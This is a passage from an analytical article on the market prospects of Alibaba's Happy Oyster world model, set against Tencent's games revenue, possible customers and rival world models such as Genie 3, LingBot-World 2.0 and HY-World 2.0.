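Tencent's games brought in 66.5 billion yuan in the third quarter, almost a third of its revenue and about 15 times as much as Alibaba's entire AI Labs and Applications division. Of this, 47.6 billion yuan came from players in China and 18.9 billion from players elsewhere. Tencent's foreign studios include Supercell, Techland and Funcom, according to 张 (2026) in *腾讯游戏第三季度收入665亿元、国际游戏收入同比下滑9%，管理层称“AI现阶段无法支撑游戏全流程开发”*, a report for the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻.

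Tencent's domestic games revenue rose 11% year on year, which shows no sign that Happy Oyster has taken business from it since April. Any loss should be easiest to find in China, where Happy Oyster is most available. International revenue fell 9%, or 4% at constant exchange rates. Tencent's results announcement attributes the decline mainly to an unusually strong quarter the year before, when several Supercell games took off on social media and Techland released Dying Light: The Beast. Total games revenue still grew 5%, according to 张 (2026), in *腾讯第三季度本土游戏收入增长11%；《影之刃零》获TGA年度最佳游戏提名*.

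The gap may be narrower in film and video. Alibaba owns the streaming site Youku, which could become Happy Oyster's first large customer. Tencent's paid subscriptions fell 5% over the year to 253 million. But Tencent also has a very large audience for short video through its messaging app WeChat, where total viewing time in the video feed rose by more than 20%. To compete with that, Alibaba would need a way to bring viewers to its dramas as well as a good generator.

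### Selling a tool and publishing a game

A publisher can earn money from one game for years. Delta Force, which Tencent launched in 2024, and the mobile version of Valorant, launched in 2025, both had record daily player numbers in the September quarter. Liu Zun, research director at the marketing company Dataeye, told 张 that Tencent's growth depends on keeping such games going and supplying new ones. The revenue figures fit this view. Happy Oyster helps only at the start of a new game's development and doesn't help publishers run existing games.

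A toolmaker earns a share of what studios spend, which is much less than what players spend. One percent of Tencent's quarterly games revenue is 665 million yuan, or about $99 million. To earn that from Happy Oyster at the Lucy 2 rate of $0.02 a second, Alibaba would have to sell 1.38 million hours of video in the quarter, or about 15,000 hours a day. An entertainment product with a mass audience could reach that volume, but designers testing ideas for a few minutes at a time probably would not.

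Alibaba and Tencent compete over game-making tools. Tencent has invested in W4 Games, whose business is built around the free game engine Godot. It has also developed 天工 (Tiangong), an open-source engine designed around AI, and has begun letting people test MagicLomix, a platform meant to cover game production in one place. Tencent's studios are among those most likely to need Happy Oyster on a large scale, but they can get tools from within their own company.

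### Who might pay for it

IT之家 reported that Alibaba named playable worlds, interactive drama and AI companions as uses when version 1.0 launched on Model Studio in July. *阿里云百炼上线世界模型HappyOyster 1.0* (DoNews, 2026) also lists tourism, but an AI model wrote that bulletin, so it is weak evidence that Alibaba is pursuing tourism. Alibaba doesn't appear to have named a paying customer in any of these fields or published user numbers.

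**Game prototyping.** Happy Oyster can help a studio judge whether an idea is worth pursuing before it models, lights and animates a scene. Studios need this kind of help. Tencent's management said in November that AI was mainly useful for producing game content and for early work on a project, and could not yet support the whole development process. But if the studio likes the prototype, it has to rebuild everything in a game engine. Happy Oyster also can't show whether the scoring is fair or a level is too hard, so it replaces concept art and mood videos more than it replaces a playable prototype.

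Interactive dramas with branching stories are expensive to film because the crew has to shoot scenes that most viewers never see. If a story has five choices with two options each, and no branches rejoin, the producer needs 62 different scenes after the opening. Each viewer watches five of them, and Happy Oyster would generate only those five.

But a producer could also make all 62 scenes in advance with a clip generator such as HappyHorse. At 30 seconds each, they would last 31 minutes. They would cost $372 even at ten times the Lucy 2 rate, which allows for a better model and some failed attempts. Live generation at the ordinary Lucy 2 rate would cost $3 per viewer, so it would cost more in total after 124 viewers. The producer could also check every prepared scene before release, while any mistakes Happy Oyster made would be seen first by viewers.

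Live generation therefore makes most sense when viewers can type whatever they like, since nobody can film or generate every possible reply in advance. Studios seem interested in interactive films more broadly. In October, 每日经济新闻 ran a headline about the first AI interactive film game licensed from the science-fiction novel The Three-Body Problem. The game had just come out on Steam, the online games shop. This suggests demand for interactive films, though not necessarily for ones generated live.

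A company could offer an AI companion with a face, a voice and a room without paying artists to model and animate them. But people may want to talk to a companion for an hour, and sessions in Directing last three minutes. An hour would take 20 sessions, and the character would have to look and behave the same in all of them. At the Lucy 2 rate, an hour a day would cost $2,160 a month, far more than most people would pay for a companion.

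Tencent has evidence of demand for a simpler kind of companion. 张 reported that Lingbao, an AI helper in Tencent's game Honor of Kings, has a daily use rate of 80%, and that an AI tutor in a related strategy game reaches 95% of new players. These are Tencent's own numbers, and they measure use of a feature built into a popular game, not whether anyone would pay for it separately. Still, Tencent could introduce its helpers to an existing audience and didn't have to generate a new video for each player.

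In tourism, a museum could use Happy Oyster to turn a painting into a street that visitors walk through, or a travel company could let customers wander around an imagined ancient city. Either would be cheaper than building the place in 3D. Happy Oyster is much less suitable for previewing a real destination, because it invents whatever lies outside the uploaded photograph and might show a beach beside a hotel that doesn't have one. Reconstructing the place from many photographs, as Tencent's WorldMirror does, would be safer.

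Interactive drama with free typing looks like the best match for Happy Oyster. It uses the model's ability to respond, doesn't need a score, and can fit into three minutes. Prototyping is probably easier to sell at first because designers will forgive more failures, but it is a small market for a model that is expensive to run.

### What a buyer can use instead

Buyers have several alternatives, and the most open one comes from Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate.

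| Product | Length | Picture | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Oyster 1.0 | Over one minute in Adventure, three minutes in Directing | Up to 720p | Chinese consumer site; limited test for businesses |
| Genie 3, as opened in January | One minute per world | 720p, 24 frames per second | US subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | About an hour | 720p, 60 frames per second | Open model that developers can run themselves |
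| HY-World 2.0 | No limit once the scene is built | Depends on the player's device | Downloadable model |

Judging by the benchmarks, Google DeepMind's Genie 3 is the safer choice for keeping places the same, though Happy Oyster is safer for precise steering. Google offered Genie 3 to the public through an experimental website, Project Genie, which suits a person exploring an idea more than a company that wants to put a world inside its own app. Alibaba's development kits are better for such a company, if Alibaba accepts it into the test.

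LingBot-World 2.0 came out in July. The main model has 14 billion parameters, and a smaller one with 1.3 billion may run on a single consumer graphics card, according to *AI 开服了*, an article by 樊雅婷 (2026) for the Chinese technology outlet 硅星人. Users can move, ride, shoot and cast spells. An AI agent monitors the scene and suggests events, such as rain or enemy reinforcements, and several people can enter the same world.

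To reach 60 frames per second, it must need either the lighter model or far more computing power than the single H20 Xu and colleagues used. 樊 also found faults, which makes the article more convincing than the Happy Oyster reviews. A horse's hooves didn't meet the ground properly, and magical explosions sometimes left the surroundings untouched. Ant concedes in its technical report that the world keeps its general appearance but not its identity. A user who opens a door, leaves and comes back may find a similar place where the door is closed.

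LingBot-World 2.0 is an open model, so a studio with good engineers and a few powerful chips can keep running the version it built its product on, even if Ant withdraws it. That is a large advantage over Happy Oyster, which fal's customers lost access to within months. The studio can also train LingBot-World 2.0 further on its own characters.

Tencent offers HY-World 2.0 for game scenes and Hy-Nomas for live video, and developers can download both. Alibaba would therefore have to win customers with convenience, price or quality. Convenience may be enough for a small drama studio that has no engineers and doesn't want to rent chips.

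### How investors and developers reacted

Investors took world models seriously before Happy Oyster existed. The day after Google opened Project Genie in January 2026, shares in Unity, which sells a widely used game engine, fell about 24%. Shares in Roblox fell about 13% and those in Take-Two, the publisher of Grand Theft Auto, about 8%. Investors evidently feared that people would one day generate games without buying engines or hiring large studios.

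Take-Two's president, Karl Slatoff, responded by telling investors that Google's Genie was not a game engine. Unity's chief executive, Matthew Bromberg, argued that a model whose output varies can't by itself provide a game that must work the same way each time. Both had obvious reasons to reassure shareholders, but their technical point is sound, since a minute of generated video is not a finished game. It is a weaker reply to the longer-term fear, because systems such as Matrix-Game 4.0 and Zing-1.0 now combine generated pictures with ordinary game code.

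The share prices also don't measure lost sales. Tencent's shares fell more than 3% the morning after its November results, but those results included a 7% fall in operating profit, which could explain the drop without world models. Tencent's management acknowledged that innovation in the games industry had slowed worldwide. A cheap way to try unusual game ideas could help, and Tencent would benefit as much as any other company.

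Many developers dislike the technology for other reasons. In the Game Developers Conference's 2026 survey, 52% of respondents said generative AI was having a negative effect on their industry, up from 30% a year earlier. The question covered every kind of generative AI, including tools for writing and code, so it doesn't measure opinions of world models specifically. But Alibaba has to sell Happy Oyster to these developers' employers, and a studio head who wants to use it for prototypes may first have to persuade the artists who make them now.
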